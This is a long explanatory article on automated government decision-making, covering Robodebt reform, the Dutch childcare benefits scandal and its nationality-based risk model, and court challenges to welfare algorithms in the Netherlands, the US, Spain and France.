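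Article 22's requirement for human involvement would probably have changed Robodebt's paperwork more than its results. The requirement for sound methods is more promising because it concerns the formula itself. The GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate is also more promising. It applies whether or not an official takes part, and recording A$1,000 of income that a person did not earn makes their data inaccurate. Either rule could have given an authority grounds to stop the scheme years before Amato, if the authority knew how the calculation worked and was willing to confront the government.

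### What became of the reform proposals

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under the same recommendation, people affected should have a clear path to review, departments' websites should explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, and departments should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems.

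Publishing the rules would have been the most direct protection against Robodebt. The averaging formula fits on one line, and a welfare lawyer could have seen from it that it did not match the fortnightly income test. An auditor of the kind proposed in recommendation 17.2 could have found the same mistake without waiting for an appeal, although the recommendation does not mention a power to halt an unlawful system.

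Both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" reform, and so far it has done little more. The Attorney-General's Department's 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, identified 46 provisions in Acts of Parliament that authorise automated decisions, with varying safeguards. Jobberns and Guihot, who examined 35 such Acts, found that Parliament had passed most of the provisions with little or no debate. The department noted that most federal systems follow relatively simple rules, so a framework limited to AI would miss most of them. It said work on the framework would inform the government's decision on an auditing body.

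In July 2026, more than a year and a half after the consultation began, the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Few agencies have disclosed their automation voluntarily in the meantime. The same article reports that the information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. None had published a policy on its use of the technology.

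The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to carry out both recommendations. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as one standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant action, tell people about automated decisions, and explain those decisions. An official would have to be able to override the results of high-risk systems. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would review and audit them.

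If such a law had existed in 2015, Human Services would have written Robodebt's risk assessment itself, and might have left averaging out of it too. An independent audit could have done more if the auditors had been able to compare the program with the statute and the department's own legal advice. The bill would also ban unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, so the ban would have added little without someone to enforce it.

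Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted the two recommendations but not implemented them, according to The Medical Republic. Her complaint is fair about the result, though the government had agreed only to consider reform. In September, OPAX listed her bill as still before Parliament, with no recorded vote.

Federal agencies are gaining new powers to automate, most recently under the NDIS law passed in August, and old systems are returning. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, were due to resume in the last week of October. The employment department said it was making the necessary computer changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had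 fixed the unlawful decisions.

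## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax administration accused parents of fraud or made them repay far more than they owed, harming tens of thousands of families. The childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, had several causes, whereas Robodebt's false debts came from one formula. Popular accounts often merge these causes into a single story about a racist algorithm.

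Part of the harm came from a rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. The tax administration also investigated entire groups of parents at once, used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

### Repaying everything for a small error

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax administration's benefits department pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check the claim, and recovers any overpayment later. This was a political choice, and it meant that families usually learned of mistakes when they had to repay money they had already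 spent.

From 2011, politicians pushed the department to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash.

Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €9,600, and the parents pay only €2,100 of the remaining €2,400. If the department reduced the benefit in proportion to the unpaid costs, they would have to repay €240. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €9,600, or 40 times as much. People had chosen that rule, although a computer could calculate the amount owed.

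### Why the courts agreed until 2019

Parents could appeal, but the highest court for these cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, upheld the repayments for years. The general act on income-dependent benefits made parents liable for the full amount of any sum the department reclaimed, and the Division interpreted this as requiring the department to reclaim everything. It also held that parents who could not show they had paid the full childcare costs were not entitled to any benefit for that year.

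On this reading, officials had no discretion. Dutch law generally requires a decision's harm to be proportionate to its purpose, but the Division did not apply that test where Parliament had left officials no choice. Dutch courts also may not review an Act of Parliament against the constitution. Lower courts mostly followed the Division, which could overturn their rulings.

On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its interpretation, holding that the department could award the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid and could weigh the parent's circumstances before deciding how much to recover. Parliament had not rewritten the provisions in the meantime, so the Division could have adopted this milder reading earlier. In 2021 it published a review of its own rulings and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

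Dutch parents got a hearing before judges with full authority to cancel their debts, but the judges ruled that the parents had to pay. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members had repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it.

### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the tax administration set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find people who organised benefit fraud, such as the owner of a childminding agency. Cases began with a tip from the police, a health inspector or another tax department. The tip might be, for example, that a childminder had too many children registered with her, or that several claimants had logged in from the same internet address.

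Staff then requested a database query on every parent connected to the tip. The computer retrieved the data and sorted it into a spreadsheet of addresses, incomes, children, bank accounts and up to two nationalities per person. Staff summarised the results in a "quick-scan", and colleagues met every two weeks to choose the next step. They relied mainly on experience because there was no fixed policy. Officials therefore chose both what data to request and whom to pursue.

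Officials asked for nationality data because they thought a group with a shared background might point to organised fraud. In one case, investigators had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, sent from an address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaian taxpayers. In January 2014 the benefits department responded by requesting data on every Ghanaian citizen who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Its own staff found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, the department retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarian applicants and classed 246 of them as risky.

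The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that nationality had ever been useful in a fraud investigation. It could not reconstruct everything, because an employee had deleted the results of a query ordered in July 2013 to count applications by nationality every month.

The best-known group case concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the department stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the department had been disproportionately harsh. A government advisory committee later found that the department had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement.

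### The risk model

The department introduced its risk classification model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it gave each new application or change a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. The model used a few dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. Its stated purpose was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large debts at the end of the year.

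According to one account, the department passed the 100 highest-scoring applications to staff each month. According to another, staff checked in principle every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of the rest. The model therefore selected applications by risk, and an official decided what happened to the claim. The official could contact the parent and ask for documents, but could not see why the model had selected the application. A high score could also hold back the draft award, delaying the parent's money until the check was finished.

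One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authority could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax administration said it went back to 2013. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, but not enough by itself to produce a high one. The model ignored which foreign nationality someone had. It counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so it did not penalise dual nationality, contrary to many accounts, although investigators did ask for second nationalities in their queries.

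The model gave applicants without Dutch citizenship a higher risk score, although citizenship was a poor indicator of who was entitled to the benefit. A Polish parent registered with a Dutch municipality, for example, had the same right to it as a Dutch parent. The model never took into account whether applicants were registered or had a residence permit, which would have shown whether a foreign applicant qualified. The department stopped using citizenship as an indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

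The finance minister later explained that the indicator came from findings in earlier inspections. Officials' suspicions could have entered the model through those findings. If inspectors checked foreigners more closely, they would find more mistakes by foreigners, and a model trained on those findings would flag more foreigners for inspection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that a seemingly neutral fact such as a postcode can stand in for nationality or ethnicity, so deleting one indicator does not necessarily remove the bias.

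### The blacklist

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) was a register, not a model. It stored suspicions of fraud that officials had entered and displayed them when colleagues looked up a name. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on the register and quotes Aleid Wolfsen, the data protection authority's chairman, as saying that for over six years people were "often wrongly labeled as fraudsters".

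The blacklist and the benefits scandal only partly overlapped. DutchNews (2022) reports that some parents caught up in the scandal were on the list, but the list covered more than benefits. A parent could also lose everything without being on it.

### One family's path

A hypothetical mother, a Polish cleaner living in Utrecht, has the childcare costs in the earlier example. In November she reports that her child will attend for more hours. The system calculates a new amount and prepares a draft award, which it would normally turn into a formal decision at the end of the month without anyone looking at it.

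The model gives her a score of 0.86, partly because she is not Dutch and the nursery is far from her home. The score holds back the draft. An official, who cannot see the reasons for the score, asks for her contract, invoices and bank statements. While checking them, he also looks at the previous year, finds that she paid €300 too little, and stops her benefit payments. He reclaims the whole €9,600. If she made the same mistake in each of three years, she owes €28,800.

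She asked to repay what she could afford each month. The department refused because it had labelled her debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, and parents with that label could not get a personal payment plan. Even spread over two years, the debt would cost her €1,200 a month.

The model chose her file and delayed her money. Officials made every later decision, under a rule that the courts upheld.

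Real debts could be much larger. The AI Incident Database reprints the story of Chermaine Leysner, a social work student with three children under six, who received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012. She worked constantly, fell into depression and burnout, and separated from the children's father. The ordeal lasted nine years. The risk model came into use the year after her bill arrived, so it cannot have selected her, though an earlier selection system might have.

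### Investigations, fines and a resignation

The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017. That July, the tax administration told the authority that the department held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The department's director did not admit until April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete. In May 2018, the system held a second nationality for 1.4 million people.

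The authority published its findings in July 2020. On 17 December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax administration and ministers, but also Parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

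The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November, fined the finance minister for three practices, which he had acknowledged were violations. The fine for the blacklist followed in April 2022.

| Practice | What the authority found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file | No lawful basis | €750,000 |
| Using citizenship in the risk model | No lawful basis; unfair because discriminatory | €1 million |
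| Using nationality in group fraud investigations | No lawful basis; unfair because discriminatory | €1 million |
| Running the FSV blacklist | No lawful basis; five further violations | €3.7 million |

Under the authority's own policy, the fine for each of the first three violations would have been at most €750,000, but the authority moved two of them into a higher category because a public body had discriminated. The GDPR allowed fines of up to €20 million for each. The authority could not count the people affected, but thought there were probably hundreds of thousands and possibly over a million.

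For the blacklist, Enforcement Tracker lists breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose, accuracy, storage time, security and consulting the internal privacy officer. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* confirms that in many cases the data were incorrect. The fine came to less than €14 for each person on the list, and none of the money went to those people.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It again held Parliament, government and the courts responsible, and warned that the same thing could recur. According to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection authority said in its annual report that summer that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms.

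### Redress up to 2026

Since December 2020, every parent the government recognises as a victim has been entitled to at least €30,000, and to more if they can show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who applied, so the minimum payments alone came to about €1.2 billion. Ministers had set aside around €500 million in 2020, and later official estimates of the total cost were more than ten times that amount.

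The number of recognised victims may overstate how many people the scandal harmed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, around half of the recognised victims did not meet the criteria, and compensating them cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the parents the state had actually wronged. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

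By the end of 2025 the government had finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Claims for additional losses are taking longer. Many go through a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, which handles about 300 a month and needs to handle at least 675 to reach everyone by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). That target implies roughly 10,000 outstanding cases, so at the September pace of about 300 a month, the last family would get an offer in mid-2029. In October the government proposed a law to set clearer steps and deadlines for the support parents receive from municipalities (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

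Authorities took some victims' children into care, and money does not settle those cases either. The government had promised to reassess all of the files, but it is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for the harm suffered by one victim's children. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If higher courts agree with the ruling, many other children could bring claims.

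### Did Article 22 apply?

The data protection authority considered Article 22 twice in its 2020 report. It first examined the routine awards, which the system calculated and issued by itself, and held that Article 40 of the Dutch implementing law permitted them. The department made too many decisions for staff to make individually, and it based them on facts the law specified about each applicant, not on profiling. Parents could also object and appeal.

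The authority applied the same reasoning to the automated recovery of benefits. In hindsight, this is the weakest part of the report, because it treated appeals as a sufficient safeguard less than nine months after the highest court had stopped upholding repayment of the full benefit.

The authority then considered the risk model. This was profiling, which Article 40 excludes, but the authority concluded that Article 22 did not apply because an official assessed every application the model selected. It did not examine whether that assessment was meaningful.

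The authority was probably right about the final decision on the benefit, because the officials had the file, could question the parent and had the power to approve the claim. Figures showing that they rejected nearly everyone the model flagged would count against this, but the report contains none.

Since the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, it is less clear that the selection itself fell outside Article 22, because a high score could delay a payment, as happened with Britain's Universal Credit advances. The authority observed in its decision imposing the fine that parents generally could not afford childcare without the benefit, so a parent whose payment was delayed by several weeks could lose a nursery place or a job. If such a delay counts as a significant effect, Article 22 covered the selection, and the department would have needed a separate law to authorise it.

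No court has ruled on this argument, and it would have helped only some of the victims. Article 22 offers little protection when an official decides to investigate a childminding agency after a tip, or adds a name to a blacklist by hand.

The rules the authority did enforce apply whether or not a human takes part. To have a lawful basis, the department had to show that it needed to use nationality for its public task. It could not, because a less intrusive indicator was available that combined citizenship with registration or a residence permit. Using nationality was also unfair, because the department treated comparable applicants differently without an objective justification. The authority counted a higher chance of a manual check as a disadvantage in itself, so it did not have to prove that any particular parent had lost money because of the model.

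The authority stopped short of finding racial discrimination. Nationality is a legal status that does not by itself reveal ethnic origin, and the authority could not establish that the department intended to sort people by race or should have foreseen that it would.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the tax authorities' false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling "baked into the design" of the model. Wolfsen likewise said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to the IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

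But Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), published alongside the same research, calls the risk model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. This fits the evidence better. If the model sent staff 100 applications a month, it selected about 3,100 during the 31 months for which the authority could document the citizenship indicator. The number may be higher, since it is unclear how many scores exceeded 0.8. Even so, the model's selections seem too few to explain tens of thousands of ruined families. Investigators of group fraud did not use the model to choose their cases, and only occasionally looked up its scores for parents they already suspected.

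The model still affected which parents suffered. The all-or-nothing rule could ruin any parent who had made a small mistake, but only if someone checked, and the model made a check more likely for people without Dutch citizenship. When the authority set the fines, it similarly wrote that all the unnecessary uses of nationality raised applicants' risk of being wrongly treated as fraudsters.

The two problems also needed different remedies. If the department had deleted the citizenship indicator in 2013, the cleaner in Utrecht might have avoided the check, but a Dutch neighbour with the same €300 shortfall could have been checked instead and lost €9,600. If the Division had ruled in 2013 as it did in 2019, either of them could have settled the matter for €240.

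## Court rulings against other automated government systems

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax ministry for using nationality without a lawful basis, which was unlawful whether or not an official had opened the parent's file. Courts elsewhere have also stopped or changed automated systems, using older law on privacy, fair procedure, rule-making, public records and discrimination. None of the rulings below depended on whether a decision was solely automated.

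### Privacy: the SyRI judgment

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. A group of public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could ask the social affairs minister to run a project in a particular area. A separate organisation merged the bodies' records, replaced names with codes and compared each person with a risk model. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including income, fines, debts, housing and education. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then examined the people the model had flagged, and could file a risk report marking someone as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell that person about the report.

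Five organisations and two individuals sued the state over the SyRI legislation. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only as far as a legitimate aim requires. The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was such an aim, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

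The government's secrecy counted heavily against it. It would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared fraudsters would adapt. It also told the court that SyRI only compared data and did not learn from them, but the judges could not check this without the model. People with risk reports also could not find out how the system had arrived at them. According to Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the court also saw a substantial risk of discrimination because the state used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

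The court thought a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but left open whether it was a solely automated decision under Article 22. The state could have argued that it was not, because analysts reviewed the matches. Under Article 8, the judges could assess the whole design, including its use of data about people the model never flagged, without having to identify a decision.

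The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, which left the government without a legal basis for the system. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, the UN expert on extreme poverty who had submitted a brief, called the ruling a "clear victory". The government did not appeal. But the court had objected to this law's safeguards, not to all linking of records to find fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents called "Super SyRI".

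### Due process: Michigan's fraud findings

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. But the federal constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process, as does Michigan's. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), US courts have treated welfare benefits that a person qualifies for as a kind of property. Before taking them away, the government normally has to explain why and give the person a chance to answer. To decide how much procedure is enough, courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, and the value and cost of extra safeguards. A high error rate therefore helps the plaintiff, whether a clerk or a computer made the errors.

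Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. When the figures differed, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

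The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, when it stopped making such findings without staff involvement. It first checked 22,427 automated cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. Its fuller review, published in 2017, also covered cases that staff had worked on.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
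|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, though staff may have handled a different mix of cases. Even so, more than four in ten of the people staff accused were wrongly accused. A rule that only required Michigan to involve a person could have left thousands of false accusations in place.

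Grant Bauserman was one of the people accused. The agency demanded nearly US$20,000 from him and seized his tax refunds, then withdrew the accusation in September 2015, the month he sued. He and two others brought a class action claiming that the state had taken their property without due process.

The state first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, since Michigan law gave them only six months. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months ran from the seizure of money, not from the fraud notice. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* records that this ruling saved the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe, but that Karl Williams had still filed too late and lost his place in the case.

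The next dispute was over compensation for harm that returning the seized money could not repair, such as an eviction or a ruined credit record. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the plaintiffs could claim damages directly under the state constitution. People can do so unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. According to *Michigan*, the Institute for Justice's guide to state law, the court also rejected governmental immunity as a defence to such claims.

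Few plaintiffs could count on the same result in federal courts, which generally cannot order a state to pay damages for past harm unless the state or Congress has lifted the state's immunity. They can, however, order state officials to obey the federal constitution in future. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts *Bauserman* with a US Supreme Court ruling from the same year that nearly closed off damages claims based directly on the federal constitution.

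Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could sue. The state settled for US$20 million in October 2022, seven years after the suit began. It had stopped issuing fraud findings without staff involvement long before then, so the case did not end the system, though it compensated people affected by it.

### Due process: Idaho's care budgets

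*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned the formula Idaho used to set annual budgets for services for adults with developmental disabilities. Through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the state pays for support that lets these adults live in their communities instead of institutions. An assessor recorded each person's abilities and needs, and the formula calculated a budget from the answers. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's variables and weights, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage, a legal database, the notices gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction.

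When participants asked for the reasons, the department called them "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants. They sued in 2012. This secrecy was itself a due process problem, because a person cannot prepare an appeal without knowing whether the formula miscounted their seizures or ignored their need for help at night.

Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) summarises the argument by Idaho's department that merely calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to a hearing or deprive anyone of property. A participant's services could not cost more than the budget unless an appeal succeeded, however, and the federal appeals court rejected the argument and upheld an order that stopped the cuts. SCHUFA later argued in Europe that its score only prepared the bank's decision, and that similar argument also failed.

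The department redrafted its notices twice, but neither redraft satisfied the trial judge, Lynn Winmill. He wrote that one version gave "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" the budget. The ACLU of Idaho reported that over $16 million in assistance was at stake, in *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

The plaintiffs had first complained about the letters, but once they could examine the formula, they challenged the budgets themselves. The state had built its model from past spending records but thrown out most of them as incomplete or unreliable, and it had not regularly tested the results. Winmill ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (March 2016) that the method was too arbitrary to satisfy due process.

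Another order, which the ACLU published as *Declaratory judgment* (2019), gave people a right to inspect the models, software and data behind their budgets, but did not cover the publisher-owned commercial test that assessors used. The state later considered a different test, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a judge held that withholding the manual from them even during appeals "defies logic". The state would have to get the manual released or choose another test.

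The court struck down the formula fairly quickly, but it could not write a replacement itself. In a 2016 settlement, the department agreed to develop a new system with participants' input. Eight years later, it had still not introduced a fair one, and the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the work (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

### Public notice: the Arkansas home-care formula

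Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient needed. The state then replaced their judgement with a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia, 2017), the plaintiffs, who had low incomes and profound physical disabilities, said the formula had cut their care by 43% on average. At that rate, someone who had received 56 hours a week would be left with about 32.

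Arkansas law requires agencies to give the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment. The plaintiffs argued that the department had not properly announced the formula, so they did not have to prove that any of these cuts was wrong. In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for them and barred the department from using the formula, which then covered about 8,000 people (Associated Press (2018)).

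A ban imposed for lack of notice lasts only until the agency gives notice, and Griffen's order allowed for an emergency rule. The department proposed one the same week to keep the formula. A month later, the Associated Press reported that Griffen had suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. But the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 in 2019, holding that the emergency rule had complied with his order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By then the state had moved to another computerised assessment.

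The duty to consult might have done more good before the formula took effect. The litigation revealed that the software mishandled some cases of cerebral palsy and diabetes. Doctors, carers and recipients could have looked for such mistakes in a proper consultation, but only if the department had published the formula in enough detail.

### Access to source code: Spain's BOSCO

Spain discounts electricity bills for vulnerable households, and a program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018 so that BOSCO could reassess them, according to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software. Configuration errors excluded thousands of vulnerable people from the discount.

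Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, asked the ministry in 2018 for BOSCO's technical documents, including its source code. The government refused to release the code, citing intellectual property, an argument that Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called an excuse. Lower courts sided with the government.

Spain's Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on 11 September 2025 and ordered the ministry to hand over the source code. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges weighed the exceptions in Spain's transparency law against the public interest in checking how the state decides who gets a benefit. They treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not merely a principle of good government. Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right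 to access the source code* interprets the ruling as preventing the state from using intellectual property to block public scrutiny.

The judgment did not find BOSCO unlawful or restore anyone's discount, so people who have been turned down still have to challenge their own refusals. But because BOSCO applies written eligibility rules, outsiders can now search the code for mistakes that affect every applicant in the same position. With a learned model, they would also need its weights and, ideally, the data.

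### Discrimination: France's family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has given recipients a score from 0 to 1 since 2010. People with scores closer to 1 are more likely to be investigated for overpayment. About 32 million people live in households that receive one of the agency's benefits, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Versions of the code that campaigners obtained gave higher scores to people who had a low income, were unemployed, lived in a poor area, paid a high rent relative to their income, or worked while receiving a disability benefit.

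In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) alleges discrimination and a disproportionate use of personal data. A later brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026), also invokes Article 22, though how far that article covers risk selection is unsettled.

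The agency responds that it excluded sensitive variables such as gender and nationality from the outset. The minutes of its ethics committee present this as evidence against direct discrimination (CNAF), and it is fairly good evidence that the system did not discriminate directly on those two grounds. It does not rebut the charge of indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

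Suppose 100,000 recipients are single parents, 85% of them women, and another 400,000 recipients are half women and half men. A model selects 5% of single parents and 1% of everyone else for a check. It selects 6,250 of the 285,000 women (2.2%) and 2,750 of the 215,000 men (1.3%). Women are therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be selected, although the model contains no information about gender.

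The agency could try to justify such a gap by showing that single parents' payments contain more errors, which might well be true because their benefits depend on more details that change during the year. The court would then have to decide whether the extra money recovered justifies the burden on this group, and whether a less unequal method would recover nearly as much. The agency detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, according to a CNAF press kit, though that total comes from all its checks and not from the score alone.

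The choice of target also weakens the agency's case. The ethics committee asked why the model looks for overpayments when mistakes can also cause underpayments. If it looked for both, officials would still visit many poor households, but some of those visits would lead to the family receiving money.

The agency introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January, after earlier refusing to release the code of the model in use. By then, ten more organisations had joined the case. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says an internal study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. According to the group's brief, the study covered both the old and new models. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is a party to the case, says the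 French rights ombudsman also confirmed the discrimination in filings to the court.

In a statement published by ENAR, a European anti-racism network, the plaintiffs said the Conseil d'État had told them that written arguments would close at the end of January 2026. They expected a public hearing that spring. They also want the case referred to the Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts throughout the EU.

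### What each ground can achieve

| Ground | What plaintiffs have to show | What it has achieved | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A disproportionate intrusion into private life | The law behind SyRI lost its force | Pass a new law with stronger safeguards |
| Due process | Loss of property without a fair procedure | Restored care budgets in Idaho, US$20 million in Michigan | Automate again with better notices, hearings and methods |
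| Public notice | A new rule without proper consultation | A temporary ban in Arkansas | Announce the same formula properly |
| Access to information | A public interest that outweighs secrecy | BOSCO's source code | Keep using the program until someone challenges its results |
| Discrimination | An unjustified disadvantage for a protected group | €2 million of the Dutch benefits fines | Change the variables or justify the disadvantage |

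Privacy law allowed the broadest challenge in these cases, because the plaintiffs could attack SyRI as a whole without first finding someone who had lost money. That matters for risk selection, since people rarely know that a model picked them. Due process claims are better suited to recovering money or keeping payments going, but the plaintiffs need an identifiable loss, and in Michigan they also had to meet a short deadline. Failure to give public notice is the easiest ground to prove, but it is also the easiest for an agency to fix.

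Access to the formula has less effect by itself, but it can help plaintiffs use the other grounds. Idaho's participants could not have shown that their budgets were arbitrary while the department kept the calculation secret. But in the Dutch SyRI case, secrecy helped to defeat the system, because the judges held the state responsible for what they could not check. Plaintiffs would probably do better under the Dutch approach, since agencies have a reason to keep a model hidden if the court expects plaintiffs to prove a defect in it.

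Article 22 might have helped most in Michigan, if it had applied there, because a regulator could have intervened before a claimant lost a tax refund. But it might not have covered claimants whose cases staff had worked on, while due process protected them too.

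## What the EU AI Act forbids governments to do

The people who challenged Michigan's fraud findings and Idaho's care budgets went to court after the state had already taken or cut their money. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to work earlier. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI by public authorities and companies, and the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act also classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Agencies may use these systems if they meet certain duties, most of which do not apply until December 2027.

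### What counts as AI

The bans and the high-risk duties apply only to systems that count as AI under Article 3(1). Ordinary software meets much of that definition, since it runs on a machine, works with some autonomy and produces results that affect people. To count as AI, a system must also infer, from the data it receives, how to produce a prediction, a decision or some other output. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" (people).

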